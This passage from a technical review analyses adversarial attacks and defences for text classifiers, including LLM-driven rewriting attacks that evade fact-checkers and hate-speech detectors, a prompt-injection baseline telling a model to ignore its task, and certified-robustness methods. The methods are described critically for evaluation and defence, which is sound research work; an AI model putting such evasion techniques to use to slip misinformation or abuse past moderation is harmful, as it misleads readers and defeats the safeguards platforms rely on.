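| Verifact | 82.4% | 2.18% (TextFooler) | 35.92% | 40.34% | 20.77% |
| ClaimBuster | 61.0% | 26.56% (CLARE) | 95.02% | 97.02% | 58.28% |

Success rates against the modern systems were 19.95% to 40.34%, far above the baselines' maximum of 3.90%. These percentages are consistent with counting only the claims that each system first judged correctly (19.95% is 86 of Perplexity's 431), and they can't be shares of all 500 claims. The paper's margins of error for the modern systems, 3.5 to 4.3 percentage points, assume 500 claims and are therefore slightly too narrow. They are also based on a single run of an attack that involves chance.

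The 97.02% for ClaimBuster is not directly comparable to the other figures, because Bethany and colleagues counted ClaimBuster as wrong when it answered that it didn't have enough information. ClaimBuster gives that answer when it finds no stored material that matches a claim, and they report that rewritten claims often led to it. Many of these successes therefore stopped the system from reaching a verdict without making it call a false claim true. That may be enough for someone who wants to keep a false claim from being flagged, but it is weak evidence of how a language model responds to rewriting.

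Some rewrites that succeeded against the modern systems may also have changed the claim, in which case the classifier's new answer could be correct. The successful rewrites were 28% to 54% longer than the originals and used more hedging words, such as "might" and "reportedly". A hedge can affect the verdict in a fact check, although Bethany and colleagues treat these differences as changes of style. Suppose a city closed nine libraries and a false claim says it closed twelve. A rewrite saying the city "might have closed" twelve is harder to call false. The automatic checks should catch the worst cases, but one of them relies on the same model that wrote the text. Three people helped set the similarity thresholds by judging 200 pairs of claims, but no one judged the successful rewrites.

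The defence reduced the success rate by 65% for ICL and by about 48% for Verifact and Perplexity. Because the simplifier removes vague qualifiers, some of that improvement may come from restoring the meaning of the original claim. Bethany and colleagues also seem to have tested the simplifier on rewrites that the attack had already found. If so, an attacker who could query the defended system might succeed more often. They don't report how simplification affects accuracy on ordinary claims.

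### Surrogates and repeated attempts

The two kinds of attack in this table had different access to the fact-checking systems, so we can't conclude from it that modern systems resist word swaps and fail on rewriting. The rewriting attack queried the real systems. The four baselines need probabilities, which those systems don't provide, so Bethany and colleagues ran them on a surrogate model, a stand-in that the attacker can query freely.

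The surrogate was a version of RoBERTa trained on an earlier collection of political claims. It classifies a claim by its wording alone, while the real systems look for evidence. A swap that fools the surrogate may exploit a word that RoBERTa associates with false claims and that has no effect on a web search. A low success rate could therefore mean that the systems withstand word swaps in general, or only that they don't make the same errors as RoBERTa.

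Another problem is that all the methods were limited to 10 queries per claim. The claims average about 100 characters, or perhaps 17 words, and TextFooler uses one query per word to rank the words by importance. If the limit applied to queries on the surrogate, TextFooler would have run out of queries before trying any replacements on most claims.

Bethany and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is "structurally asymmetric", but argue that the variant with fixed instructions resolves the problem. That variant succeeded on 14.55% to 35.92% of claims against the modern systems, and they conclude that most of the gap comes from rewriting itself. This doesn't follow, because the variant also queried the real systems. Comparing it with the full attack shows that revising the instructions adds 4 to 10 percentage points. To measure the effect of rewriting, they would have needed to test word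 swaps with the same access to those systems.

Access matters partly because it allows an attack to try again. If every attempt has the same independent chance p of success, ten attempts succeed with probability

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

For the variant with fixed instructions, p would need to be only 1.6% to give the total of 14.55% against Perplexity, 2.2% to give 20.11% against ICL, and 4.4% to give 35.92% against Verifact. These values are close to the baselines' rates, so a test that gave each word-swapped claim a single try at the real system would put word swapping at a large disadvantage. The true chance per attempt was probably higher, since some claims are easier to disguise than others. The full attack, for example, made 60% to 75% of its successes in the first four attempts, compared with about 45% if every attempt had the same chance. Repeated attempts therefore probably explain only part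 of the gap.

The baselines also include more than word swaps. CLARE can insert words and merge neighbouring ones, and DeepWordBug and TextBugger edit characters. CLARE had the highest rate of any baseline against ICL, but a lower rate than TextFooler against Verifact and Perplexity. If the gap depended only on whether an attack can change a text's length, CLARE should have done clearly better than TextFooler.

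The results from Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B further suggest that access to the target could account for much of the gap between rewriting and word swaps. Rewriting with direct access succeeded on 20% to 40% of texts, while unguided word-level attacks without that access succeeded on less than 4%. Word swaps succeeded on 18% to 46% when the target's stated confidence guided them, and on 10% to 31% when SSPAttack used only the target's labels. The studies used different tasks, models and query limits, so the overlapping ranges don't prove that the two kinds of change are equally effective.

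*Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2024) compares rewriting and word-swap attacks that both have access to the target classifier. Its rewriting attack, TREPAT, uses a language model to propose rewrites and the target's probabilities to choose among them. On BERT classifiers, TREPAT did better than the word-swap attack BERT-Attack on longer texts, though its examples were not always the closest in meaning to the originals. Rewriting may therefore have an advantage that access to the target doesn't explain, but this advantage depends on length and may not extend to PolitiFact's claims, which are only a sentence or two long.

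### When the rewrite removes the offence

*From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) reports still higher success rates for rewriting. The researchers attacked GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, a larger relative of Llama-3-8B, on spam, hate speech, toxic comments and false political statements. They used about 100 texts per dataset, except for one of the two spam sets, where they used 300, and attacked only the texts the target had classified correctly.

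Their main attack, Dynamic Deceptor, uses four copies of a language model. One explains why the target might have chosen its label, another turns the explanation into instructions, a third rewrites the text, and a fourth scores its similarity to the original from 1 to 10. The attack has access only to the target's label and runs for up to eight rounds of feedback. Another version, Static Deceptor, uses less computation and leaves out the first two steps.

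The main baseline is PromptAttack, in which a language model follows fixed instructions to add typos, swap words or paraphrase. The table gives attack success rates.

| Dataset | GPT-4o, Dynamic | GPT-4o, Static | GPT-4o, PromptAttack | Llama-3-70B, Dynamic | Llama-3-70B, Static | Llama-3-70B, PromptAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMS spam | 51.51% | 25.25% | 1.00% | 63.54% | 73.96% | 0.00% |
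| Other spam | 47.36% | 44.06% | 0.00% | 61.28% | 75.42% | 0.00% |
| Hate speech | 96.81% | 92.00% | 0.00% | 98.88% | 89.66% | 1.14% |
| Toxic comments | 75.00% | 75.00% | 0.00% | 86.00% | 60.00% | 0.00% |
| False statements | 65.48% | 63.10% | 1.15% | 100.00% | 100.00% | 0.00% |

PromptAttack failed almost completely, even though its changes include paraphrases. If language models were simply weak against rewriting, some of those paraphrases should have worked. Unlike PromptAttack, the Deceptor attacks had feedback from the target. Sultana and colleagues did not include a word-swap attack with feedback, so their study can't be used to rank word swaps against rewriting either.

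A second baseline, CombinedAttack, uses prompt injection: it inserts an instruction to ignore the task and give another answer. It succeeded on 38% to 100% of texts against Llama-3-70B and on less than 6% against GPT-4o. Prompt injection tests whether a model follows instructions hidden in its input, not whether it misreads a spam message.

The Deceptor attacks also had more freedom to change the meaning. In one published example, the original tweet rates a woman out of ten and insults her. The rewrite replaces the insult with "this person", and GPT-4o no longer labels the tweet hateful or offensive, which is arguably correct for the new text. In another, a false statement that a congressman was "responsible for" a federal loan guarantee becomes a statement that he "supported" it, a weaker claim that needs its own fact check.

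Sultana and colleagues found this pattern when they read the results. Rewritten hate speech and toxic comments seemed less aggressive, which they describe as "neutralizing effects". In spam, placeholders often replaced links and phone numbers. They suggest that a spammer could put the details back, but the classifier might then recognise the message again. Many of Static Deceptor's successes against Llama-3-70B on spam were short fragments of the original message, which helps explain why it beat the more elaborate attack there.

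These texts passed the similarity check because another language model scored the similarity. Sultana and colleagues chose this method over sentence encoders because encoders can miss opposite meanings. The Universal Sentence Encoder gives a score of 0.82 to two sentences that call the same project "a complete success" and "a complete failure", while GPT-4o gives them the lowest score. But a language model that detects opposite meanings may still not detect that a rewrite has removed an insult. For hate speech rewritten by Llama-3-70B, the average encoder similarity was only 0.10, compared with the 0.84 that Formento and colleagues required. No independent annotators labelled the rewritten texts, so the share of real errors is unknown.

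If rewriting changed the correct labels of some texts, that could also explain why the examples worked so well on other models. Sultana and colleagues tested Dynamic Deceptor's successful examples on classifiers that were not used in the attack. Between 68% and 100% of the texts fooled these classifiers too, with hate speech at 100%. They interpret this as strong transfer of the attack, but if a rewrite has removed the hateful content, every good classifier should change its answer.

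The same doubt applies to Sultana and colleagues' test of paraphrasing as a defence. Paraphrasing the attacked texts restored the correct label for 14% to 40% of the spam, but for less than 4% of the hate speech. They suggest that the paraphrasing model avoids hateful language and so softens the text further. The attack may also have already removed the hateful content, leaving nothing for the paraphrase to restore.

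## Which errors escape every attack that preserves meaning?

Substitution, insertion and paraphrase attacks usually look only for changed predictions, so they miss errors in which the prediction should have changed but did not. Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, call these errors obstinate, and call an error fickle if the prediction changes although the correct label does not. Let O(x) be the correct label of x, and suppose that the classifier f labelled x correctly. The conditions are then:

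- Fickle: f(x′) ≠ f(x) and O(x′) = O(x)
- Obstinate: f(x′) = f(x) and O(x′) ≠ O(x)

### A single "not"

Suppose a sentiment classifier gives "I would recommend this film" a 0.95 probability of being positive, and inserting "not" lowers the probability to 0.80. The classifier still answers "positive", which is now wrong.

| Changed text | Classifier answers "positive" | Classifier answers "negative" |
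|---|---|---|
| "I would recommend this movie" | correct, attack fails | error, attack succeeds |
| "I would not recommend this film" | error, attack fails | correct, attack succeeds |

The attack gives the negated sentence the opposite of the correct score. A perfect check on meaning would discard that sentence before the attack scored it, so the better an attack preserves meaning, the less likely it is to expose this error. Letting the attack reach more sentences would not help, because changing the single word "would" to "wouldn't" already reverses the sentence's meaning.

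An attack can sometimes find the same misclassified sentence by starting from a different text. If the classifier correctly labels "I would advise against this film" as negative, a paraphrase attack could change it to "I would not recommend this film" and count the classifier's wrong answer as a success. But the test data would have to contain a suitable text that the classifier gets right. If the classifier gets every version of a statement wrong, a meaning-preserving attack has no correctly labeled version to start from.

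### Contrast sets

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had researchers edit test examples by hand, usually to change the correct label. The edited versions of one example form a contrast set. In one film review, "the premise is promising" became "the premise is perfect", and a failure to connect with the audience became a deep connection.

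The editors did not consult a model as they worked, because that would have biased the examples towards one model's weaknesses. Most edits took one to three minutes. Gardner and colleagues covered ten datasets, including the four below. The consistency column gives the share of sets in which the model correctly handled the original and every edited version.

| Task | Model | Original texts | Edited texts | Consistency |
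|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of IMDB reviews | BERT | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% |
| Whether a statement supports a claim | RoBERTa | 90.3% | 85.7% | 78.8% |
| Which of two events came first | CogCompTime2.0 | 73.2% | 63.3% | 40.6% |
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage | RoBERTa | 86.1% | 71.1% | 59.0% |

Researchers who had not written the edits scored almost as well on the edited reviews as on the originals (93.9% versus 94.3%).

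The IMDB figures also suggest what kind of error BERT made. Its error rates were 6.2% on original reviews and 15.8% on edited ones. These add up to 22.0%, almost exactly the share of pairs with at least one error (22.2%), so BERT can rarely have got both versions wrong. Because there are only two labels and the edits reverse the sentiment, getting just one version wrong means giving both the same label. BERT therefore seems to have missed the change of sentiment in about a fifth of the pairs, assuming its accuracy on these originals matched the reported figure.

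Contrast sets can reveal errors but can't prove their absence, since nobody can write every relevant edit. They are also hard to automate, because a program that reliably changed the correct label would have to determine the new label, which is the task the classifier is supposed to perform.

### CheckList

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, avoid much of the handwork with templates. Their method, CheckList, borrows from software testing and has three types of test:

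- A minimum functionality test uses simple texts with known labels, such as "I didn't love the food."
- An invariance test makes an edit that should leave the prediction alone, such as changing a place name.
- A directional test makes an edit that should move the prediction a certain way. Adding "You are lame." to a tweet about an airline should not make it more positive.

A word-swap attack is in effect an invariance test with a search attached. The other two types can catch obstinate errors.

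Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues tested three commercial sentiment services in November 2019, along with BERT and RoBERTa models trained on SST-2. The table gives failure rates on sentences that follow the same pattern as each example.

| Example | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The food is not poor." | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% | 13.2% | 2.6% |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 100.0% | 90.4% | 100.0% | 84.8% | 7.2% |
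| "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." | 98.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 74.0% | 30.2% |
| "Do I think the pilot was fantastic? No." | 96.8% | 90.8% | 81.6% | 55.4% | 54.8% |

A failure rate of 100% means a service failed on every variant of one construction, so it doesn't measure how often the service misreads negation in real reviews. But ordinary test data can hide the problem. On the SST-2 validation sentences that contained a negation, BERT was 91.5% accurate and RoBERTa 93.9%.

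In a two-hour study with 18 participants, those who used CheckList's templates and list of language skills found an average of 6.2 bugs they considered worth fixing, compared with 2.2 for those who used neither.

### Deleting words while the prediction holds

TextFooler starts with the most important words, while Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, used a similar ranking but started with the least important. Their method, input reduction, deletes the least important word, recalculates the ranking and repeats for as long as the prediction stays the same. A beam search looks for the shortest text that still gets the original prediction.

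On SNLI, with the first sentence of each pair left intact, the second could be shortened to an average of 1.5 words without changing the answer of a network older than BERT. In one pair, the first sentence described a well-dressed man and woman dancing in the street. The second, "Two man is dancing on the street", was cut to "dancing". The network still answered "contradiction", though its confidence fell from 97.7% to 70.6%.

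Crowd workers could no longer do the task reliably. Their accuracy fell from 76.40% to 27.66% on entailed pairs, from 76.20% to 60.60% on contradictions, and only slightly, from 55.40% to 52.66%, on neutral pairs.

These errors are not quite obstinate, because a sentence cut to one word often has no correct label. The right response is low confidence. Feng and colleagues therefore trained the network further to maximise

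Σ log f(y | x) + λ Σ H(f(y | x̃))

The first sum rewards correct answers on ordinary texts x. In the second, x̃ is a shortened text and H is entropy, which is highest when the network assigns every label the same probability. The weight λ sets the balance between the two sums. Accuracy on SNLI stayed at 85.7%, but the average shortened sentence grew only from 1.5 to 2.2 words, so the training did little to stop the network from answering based on fragments.

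### Obstinate errors in current models

Large language models still make obstinate errors, though the clearest recent measurements come from question answering. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked eight models pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" When GPT-5.6 Luna answered the first question correctly, it gave the same answer to the second 52.0% of the time. The rate was 39.7% for Claude Sonnet 5 and ranged from 37.4% to 71.1% across all eight models.

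Models were more likely to repeat their original answer to a negated question when they were more confident in that answer. Yoon and colleagues traced this in open models to a mechanism that suppresses the original answer and promotes a preferred alternative. The mechanism fails if the suppression is too weak. But people rarely ask questions like "What is not the capital of Spain?", and a model might treat the "not" as a mistake. The repetition rates are therefore a poor estimate of how often these models would misread a negative review.

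Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, found similar behaviour in six models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on programming problems. They made changes such as "max" to "min" and ran the resulting code against the tests for the original problem. It still passed 46% of the time, so they conclude that the models reacted to the change in only 54% of cases. The true share may be lower, because the models failed about 8% to 15% of the problems before any edit. However, the prompts still contained function names that described the old task, and the pass rate fell to 34% when a neutral name replaced them.

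Evidence from classification is less direct. *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (2025) tests whether models can detect false or unsupported statements. After negation, Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 76.5% to 55.3% on question answering and from 78.3% to 45.0% on dialogue. But a fall in accuracy doesn't show how many predictions stayed the same. *Reasoning Beyond Labels* (2025) reports large drops for mid-sized and open models when the sentiment of a message was reversed. Incomplete outputs caused part of the drop, though, and some rewrites also changed the mix of languages.

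Hate speech detection is a more natural test, because quoting an insult to condemn it changes the correct label. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) finds that language models struggle most with replies that do this, such as "If you say 'I hate gay people,' then you are a bigot!" Its texts come from HateCheck, a suite of 3,728 test cases. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) uses the suite to audit four current models and counts 600 pairs of cases with different labels and 1,446 with the same label. HateCheck can therefore measure both how often a classifier misses a change in the correct label and how often it changes its answer when the correct label stays the same.

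### When robustness makes a classifier obstinate

Many defences reward a classifier for ignoring small changes, but some small changes alter the correct label. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) explain this conflict using a distance measure in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. The measure fits the task only if, for any input x, every input with the same correct label is closer to x than any input with a different label.

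Edit distance does not meet this condition. "I would not recommend this film" is one edit from the original, while "Anyone who likes thrillers should see it" is still favourable but much further away. A classifier that keeps its answer for every text within the larger distance must get the negated sentence wrong. A better measure would be hard to find, because a perfect one would solve the classification task. Anyone could then label a new text by copying the label of its nearest neighbour.

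Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated the problem on handwritten digits. They tested a classifier that was proven to keep its correct answer on 87% of test images under any change within a set limit per pixel. They then edited digits by hand within that limit, often making them look like different digits to people. On images the proof covered, the classifier kept its original answer even when the edit had made that answer wrong. It agreed with people on only 12% of the edited images.

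Chen, Ji and Evans looked for the same trade-off in text. Their fickle attack works much like TextFooler, with no limit on the number of synonym swaps. Their obstinate attack replaces one word with an antonym from WordNet and succeeds if the prediction stays the same. They used two tasks in which an antonym is likely to change the label, MNLI without its neutral pairs and QQP, a set of question pairs from Quora. In QQP, they attacked only pairs labelled as duplicates. "What's the difference between analog and digital system?" became "What's the sameness between analog and digital system?", and BERT still classified it as a duplicate of a question about the difference.

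The table gives attack success rates against BERT under ordinary training, two defences (SAFER and A2T), and the paper's own method, Balanced Adversarial Training (BAT). SAFER randomly swaps synonyms in the training texts, and A2T is a form of ordinary adversarial training.

| Training | MNLI, synonyms | MNLI, antonyms | QQP, synonyms | QQP, antonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.63% | 57.48% | 21.16% | 44.94% |
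| A2T | 21.67% | 56.51% | 14.71% | 36.27% |
| SAFER | 10.61% | 63.33% | 4.83% | 50.10% |
| BAT | 25.70% | 34.25% | 15.73% | 16.24% |

SAFER made both BERT and RoBERTa much less fickle but more obstinate. On MNLI, for example, the success rate of antonym attacks against RoBERTa rose from 55.86% to 67.15%. A2T slightly reduced this rate for BERT on MNLI and clearly reduced it on QQP, while the rates for RoBERTa rose by only one to two points. Chen, Ji and Evans describe both defences as more vulnerable to obstinate errors, but their results support this consistently only for SAFER.

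The source of the synonyms may explain part of the effect. According to the paper, they came from GloVe, a standard set of word vectors. Unless those vectors were counter-fitted (adjusted to move antonyms apart), some of the words treated as synonyms would be antonyms, and SAFER would have trained the classifier to ignore those swaps. The trade-off also depended on the type of edit. When Chen, Ji and Evans added or removed negations instead of swapping antonyms, they found a trade-off on QQP but no significant one on MNLI.

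BAT trains on both kinds of edit. For each text x, it makes a version x_f with synonyms and a version x_o with an antonym, then adds this penalty to the ordinary training loss:

λ · max(0, d(x, x_f) + m − d(x, x_o))

Here d is the distance between the classifier's internal vectors for two texts, m is the required gap, and λ is the penalty's weight. With m = 1 and invented distances of 0.1 to the synonym version and 0.2 to the antonym version, the penalty before weighting is 0.9. If training increases the antonym distance to 0.8, the penalty falls to 0.3.

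Compared with ordinary training, BAT reduced both kinds of error without lowering BERT's accuracy on unaltered text, but it protected against synonym swaps much less than SAFER did. The antonyms used in BAT's training came from the same source as those in the test, so the results don't establish whether it would help with a contrast set.

Nobody checked whether the antonyms changed the correct labels, and Chen, Ji and Evans acknowledge that some would not. For example, "the weather is great, we should go out and have fun" still supports having outdoor activities if "great" becomes "bad". Their attack looks for swaps that leave the prediction unchanged, so it may favour swaps that also leave the correct label unchanged. The antonym success rates therefore probably overestimate the rate of real errors, and BAT may partly teach a classifier to react to any antonym, relevant or not.

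### Who gains from an obstinate classifier?

One objection is that these tests measure language competence and have little to do with security. A spammer gains nothing by reversing the meaning of a message. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues themselves say that CheckList can't be used directly for worst-case security problems, and people who write contrast sets don't search for the most damaging edit.

The objection fails when an attacker has a text that the classifier already judges favourably and wants to change its meaning. *Fake News Detection via NLP is Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks* (2019) describes ways to do this to a news article, such as exaggerating facts, swapping who did what to whom, or inventing a causal link. These changes leave the writing style almost the same. *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News* (2019) tested a detector that relies on style.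 The detector completely failed to notice when two statements in an article had been negated, and did little better with ten. People did better but also accepted many of the altered statements, although the added negation had really changed the meaning in only 60% of those cases.

Students could exploit automatic essay scoring in a similar way. *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems* (2020) found that adding irrelevant lines from songs, speeches or Wikipedia barely changed the marks from some scorers, though another lowered its marks sharply. Moderation may be vulnerable too. Chen, Ji and Evans report almost 100% success in a trial where they added toxic words to comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. They left this dataset out of their main results because it offered no trade-off to study.

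A security test for obstinate errors, where a classifier keeps its label even though an edit has changed the correct one, needs the correct label for the edited text. *An Adversarial Benchmark for Fake News Detection Models* (2022) negates the sentences in a text and counts how often the predicted label flips, on the assumption that an ideal detector would give a text and its negation opposite labels. That works for a single claim. But if one sentence in a five-sentence article is false, negating all five makes the other four false, so "fake" is the correct label both times.

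## Does a defence against substitution protect against other attacks?

Researchers usually test adversarial training with the same attack that supplied the training examples. Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, call the resulting improvement "hardly surprising". They tested their own method, A2T, on attacks that it had not trained on. A2T minimises the classifier's average error on two kinds of text:

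L(x, y) + α L(x′, y)

Here L is the error, x is an ordinary training text with label y, x′ is an adversarial version of x, and α is a weight, set to 1. Before each round of training, a program attacks the training texts until it has produced adversarial examples equal in number to 20% of the training set.

The A2T attack is a variant of TextFooler that needs less computation. It uses the same kind of counter-fitted embeddings, but ranks the words with a single gradient calculation instead of deleting each one in turn, and it checks similarity with a smaller network. Attacking 1,000 IMDB reviews took 5,988 seconds, compared with 17,268 for TextFooler. The table gives attack success rates against BERT before and after A2T training. PSO is a particle swarm attack with HowNet candidates.

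| Attack in the test | IMDB | MR | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T's own attack | 42.9% → 12.7% | 20.9% → 13.2% | 25.4% → 11.5% | 53.3% → 15.6% |
| TextFooler | 85.0% → 66.0% | 91.6% → 90.6% | 55.9% → 57.9% | 97.5% → 92.2% |
| PWWS | 87.5% → 70.9% | 82.1% → 80.4% | 67.9% → 65.4% | 98.5% → 97.5% |
| BAE | 60.5% → 46.7% | 52.6% → 51.5% | 37.8% → 34.4% | 76.7% → 75.9% |
| PSO | 43.8% → 16.5% | 81.6% → 73.2% | 40.3% → 26.4% | 92.1% → 89.1% |

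On IMDB, the training helped against every attack. On the other datasets, it did little against TextFooler, PWWS and BAE, and TextFooler's success rate on Yelp rose slightly. A2T's own attack has strict similarity constraints, so the classifier probably learned to handle close synonyms but not the less similar words that attacks with looser constraints can use.

A defence against one kind of word swap can also fail against another that gets its replacement words from a different source. Yoo and Qi trained another BERT model on replacement words that a language model had predicted from the context. On MR, this lowered the success rate of BAE, which gets its words in a similar way, from 52.6% to 43.8%. On Yelp, it raised TextFooler's success rate from 55.9% to 67.7%.

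Testing a defence only on examples that fooled another model can hide its remaining weaknesses. Yoo and Qi collected TextFooler examples that had fooled an ordinary BERT model on Yelp and gave them to the A2T-trained model, which classified 87.17% of them correctly. But when they ran TextFooler on the A2T-trained model itself to generate new examples, the attack succeeded 57.9% of the time.

All these attacks swap words, and Yoo and Qi claim nothing about other families. They did also try training on text translated into German and back. This reduced the success of A2T's attack from 42.9% to 33.1% on IMDB and from 53.3% to 48.3% on SNLI, so training on rewrites gave some protection against word swaps. They did not test whether training on word swaps protects against rewrites. The evidence for character edits is discouraging, since Abad Rocamora and colleagues' training on them left BERT about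 as vulnerable as before to TextFooler, a word-swap attack.

### Training against single-word changes

Many attacks succeed by changing only one word. Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024), in *Single Word Change is All You Need*, found that this was true of 49.2% of TextFooler's successes on MR and 66.2% of CLARE's. On AG News, the shares were 17.0% and 38.6%. They therefore measured how much damage each word in a classifier's vocabulary V could do:

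- κ(w) is the share of correctly classified texts whose prediction changes when w replaces some word in them.
- ρ is the share of all pairs of a text and a word for which no such replacement changes the prediction.

The two are related by

ρ = 1 − (1/|V|) Σ κ(w)

so ρ depends on the average word, whereas an attacker can choose the most damaging one. Suppose a vocabulary had three words, with κ values of 0.9, 0 and 0. Then ρ would be 0.7, although an attacker could change the prediction for 90% of the texts with the first word alone.

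Neither measure checks whether the text has kept its meaning. A good sentiment classifier should change its answer when "terrible" replaces "wonderful", but ρ counts this change as a weakness. A classifier could reach a perfect score by ignoring changes that matter, which is the obstinate error of the antonym tests.

The defence, SP-Defense, adds texts with one changed word to the training data. It chooses some of the new words at random, some with gradients, and some because they are much more common in other classes. Across four datasets, it raised ρ by 14.6% for one classifier and 13.9% for another, and lowered the success rate of Xu and colleagues' own single-word attack by 30.4% and 21.2%, respectively. They also report lower success rates for existing attacks that change several words.

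In one of the errors that prompted this work, inserting "online" into business news repeatedly made a classifier label it as technology. But κ and ρ count only replacements, so a classifier could score well on both and still make this error.

### A proof over synonyms and one added word

Certified robustness covers every text in a defined set, so no new attack can find an error within that set. For word swaps, Jia and colleagues used interval bound propagation. They take the vectors of a word and all its permitted replacements, and record the lowest and highest value in each dimension. From these ranges, they calculate lower and upper bounds on the values that each layer of the network could produce. If the lower bound on the correct label's score is above the upper bound for every other label, no combination of permitted swaps can change the prediction.

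Here is an invented classifier simple enough to check by hand. It gives each word one number, adds the numbers and labels the text "positive" if the total is above zero.

| Word | Its own value | Range over its permitted replacements |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 |
| superb | 2.0 | 1.2 to 2.3 |
| comedy | 0.3 | −0.1 to 0.4 |
| Total | 2.3 | 1.1 to 2.7 |

The total can't fall below 1.1, so the classifier provably labels every permitted version of "a superb comedy" positive. If "French" has a value of −2.5, perhaps because the training data contained many bad reviews of French films, then "a superb French comedy" scores −0.2 and the classifier labels it negative. The proof is still correct, because it covered only three-word texts and this one has four words.

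In a real network, the calculation has the further disadvantage of being pessimistic. The boxes contain many points that don't correspond to any word, and the ranges tend to widen from layer to layer, so the method may fail to certify a text that no swap could break. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, try to reduce this problem by training the network to be less sensitive to its inputs. They calculate a growth bound matrix M, in which each entry limits how steeply one output can change with one input:

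|∂Fᵢ/∂xⱼ| ≤ Mᵢⱼ for every possible input x

If an attacker changes each input number xⱼ by δⱼ, output i can change by at most

Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ |δⱼ|

If the limits are 0.5 and 0.2 and the changes are 0.3 and 0.4 (invented values), the output moves by at most 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.23. Training includes the sum of all the entries of M in the loss, which pushes the limits down.

Bouri and Saoud report a certified accuracy of 84.3% on IMDB, about 16.7% higher than interval bound propagation. They tested LSTMs, convolutional networks and S4, a newer kind of network for processing sequences, so the result does not cover BERT-type models or large language models. It also covers only the same kind of changes as the 2019 proof, in which every word stays in place or is replaced by a near neighbour. Adding a word at the start of a review shifts every later word by one position, so the network receives a different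 vector at almost every position, and the sum of possible changes becomes far too large to guarantee anything.

### Four operations in Text-CRS

*Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) extended certification to reordering, insertion and deletion. It uses randomised smoothing, in which a system adds random noise to many copies of an input, classifies each copy and answers with the most common label. If one label wins by a wide enough margin, a small change to the input provably can't alter the answer. The proof doesn't depend on the network's internals, so it works for large models too. The guarantee holds with a stated level of confidence because the system samples only some of the possible copies.

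Text-CRS places each text in a fixed number of slots and fills the empty ones with padding. It describes every operation as changing the vectors in the slots, rearranging them, or both. A synonym swap changes a vector, and reordering moves vectors between slots. An insertion changes one vector into that of the new word and moves it into position, while a deletion changes a word into padding and moves it to the end. Each operation has its own kind of noise and its own guarantee.

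Zhang and colleagues tested an LSTM and BERT on AG News, Amazon reviews and IMDB, and reported an average certified accuracy of 81.7% in tests with five attacks. That figure combines guarantees over different sets of texts, so it doesn't mean that 81.7% of texts are safe from any single inserted word.

Huang and colleagues, whose CERT-ED method measures edit distance directly, argue that the Text-CRS guarantees for insertion and deletion are far narrower than they seem. If a text fills all ten of its slots, Text-CRS puts a new word at the front by moving the last slot forward nine places and each of the other nine back one, a total movement of 18. The guarantee covers a total of at most 10, the number of slots, even if the classifier is completely certain. Their calculation assumes the worst case, and a short text with plenty of padding would need less movement. For insertions, the guarantee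 also limits how much a vector can change, and this limit is smaller than the largest distance between two words' vectors, so some inserted words fall outside the guarantee wherever they are placed.

Text-CRS does certify some insertions and deletions, which earlier methods did not. An attacker can simply choose the others.

### Voting on texts with most words missing

CERT-ED also uses randomised smoothing, but it adds noise by deleting words. It makes many copies of a text and removes each word from each copy with a fixed probability, such as 90%. A RoBERTa classifier then labels each shortened copy, and CERT-ED chooses the final label by vote. Huang and colleagues first fine-tune the classifier on texts shortened in the same way.

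The guarantee comes from counting the copies in which all of an attacker's changes are deleted. Suppose the attacker replaces six words. With a deletion rate of 0.9, all six replacements are deleted from 0.9⁶ ≈ 53.1% of the copies, and those copies match copies of the original with the same positions deleted. The other 46.9% might all switch from the correct label to its closest rival. Each switch takes one vote from the correct label and adds one to the rival's total, so the lead can shrink by at most 2 × 46.9%, or about 93.7 percentage points. A correct label that originally led by 97% to 3%, a lead of 94 points, would still win.

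In general, let p be the deletion rate, μ₁ a lower bound on the winning label's share of the vote, and μ₂ an upper bound on the runner-up's. The certified radius, the number of word edits that provably can't change the answer, is

r = ⌊log_p((2 + μ₂ − μ₁)/2)⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. Huang and colleagues prove that replacements are the worst case, so the same radius covers any mixture of insertions, deletions and replacements.

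This formula also limits the radius, even when the vote is unanimous, to 3 edits at a deletion rate of 80%, 6 at 90%, and 13 at 95%. A larger radius therefore requires a higher deletion rate, which leaves the classifier fewer words to work from. At 99%, an AG News item of average length (38 words) keeps less than half a word per copy on average, and accuracy falls to 25.05%, no better than guessing among four labels.

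The table gives results at the deletion rates Huang and colleagues chose for each dataset. Both accuracy columns are for unaltered texts, and the guarantees hold with 95% confidence.

| Dataset | Average words | Ordinary RoBERTa | CERT-ED | Median certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 38 | 94.84% | 93.33% | 2 edits |
| IMDB | 231 | 93.47% | 88.26% | 2 edits |
| Spam emails | 228 | 98.02% | 97.81% | 6 edits |
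| Unreliable news | 270 | 99.16% | 98.28% | 6 edits |
| Satirical news | 385 | 94.22% | 92.07% | 8 edits |

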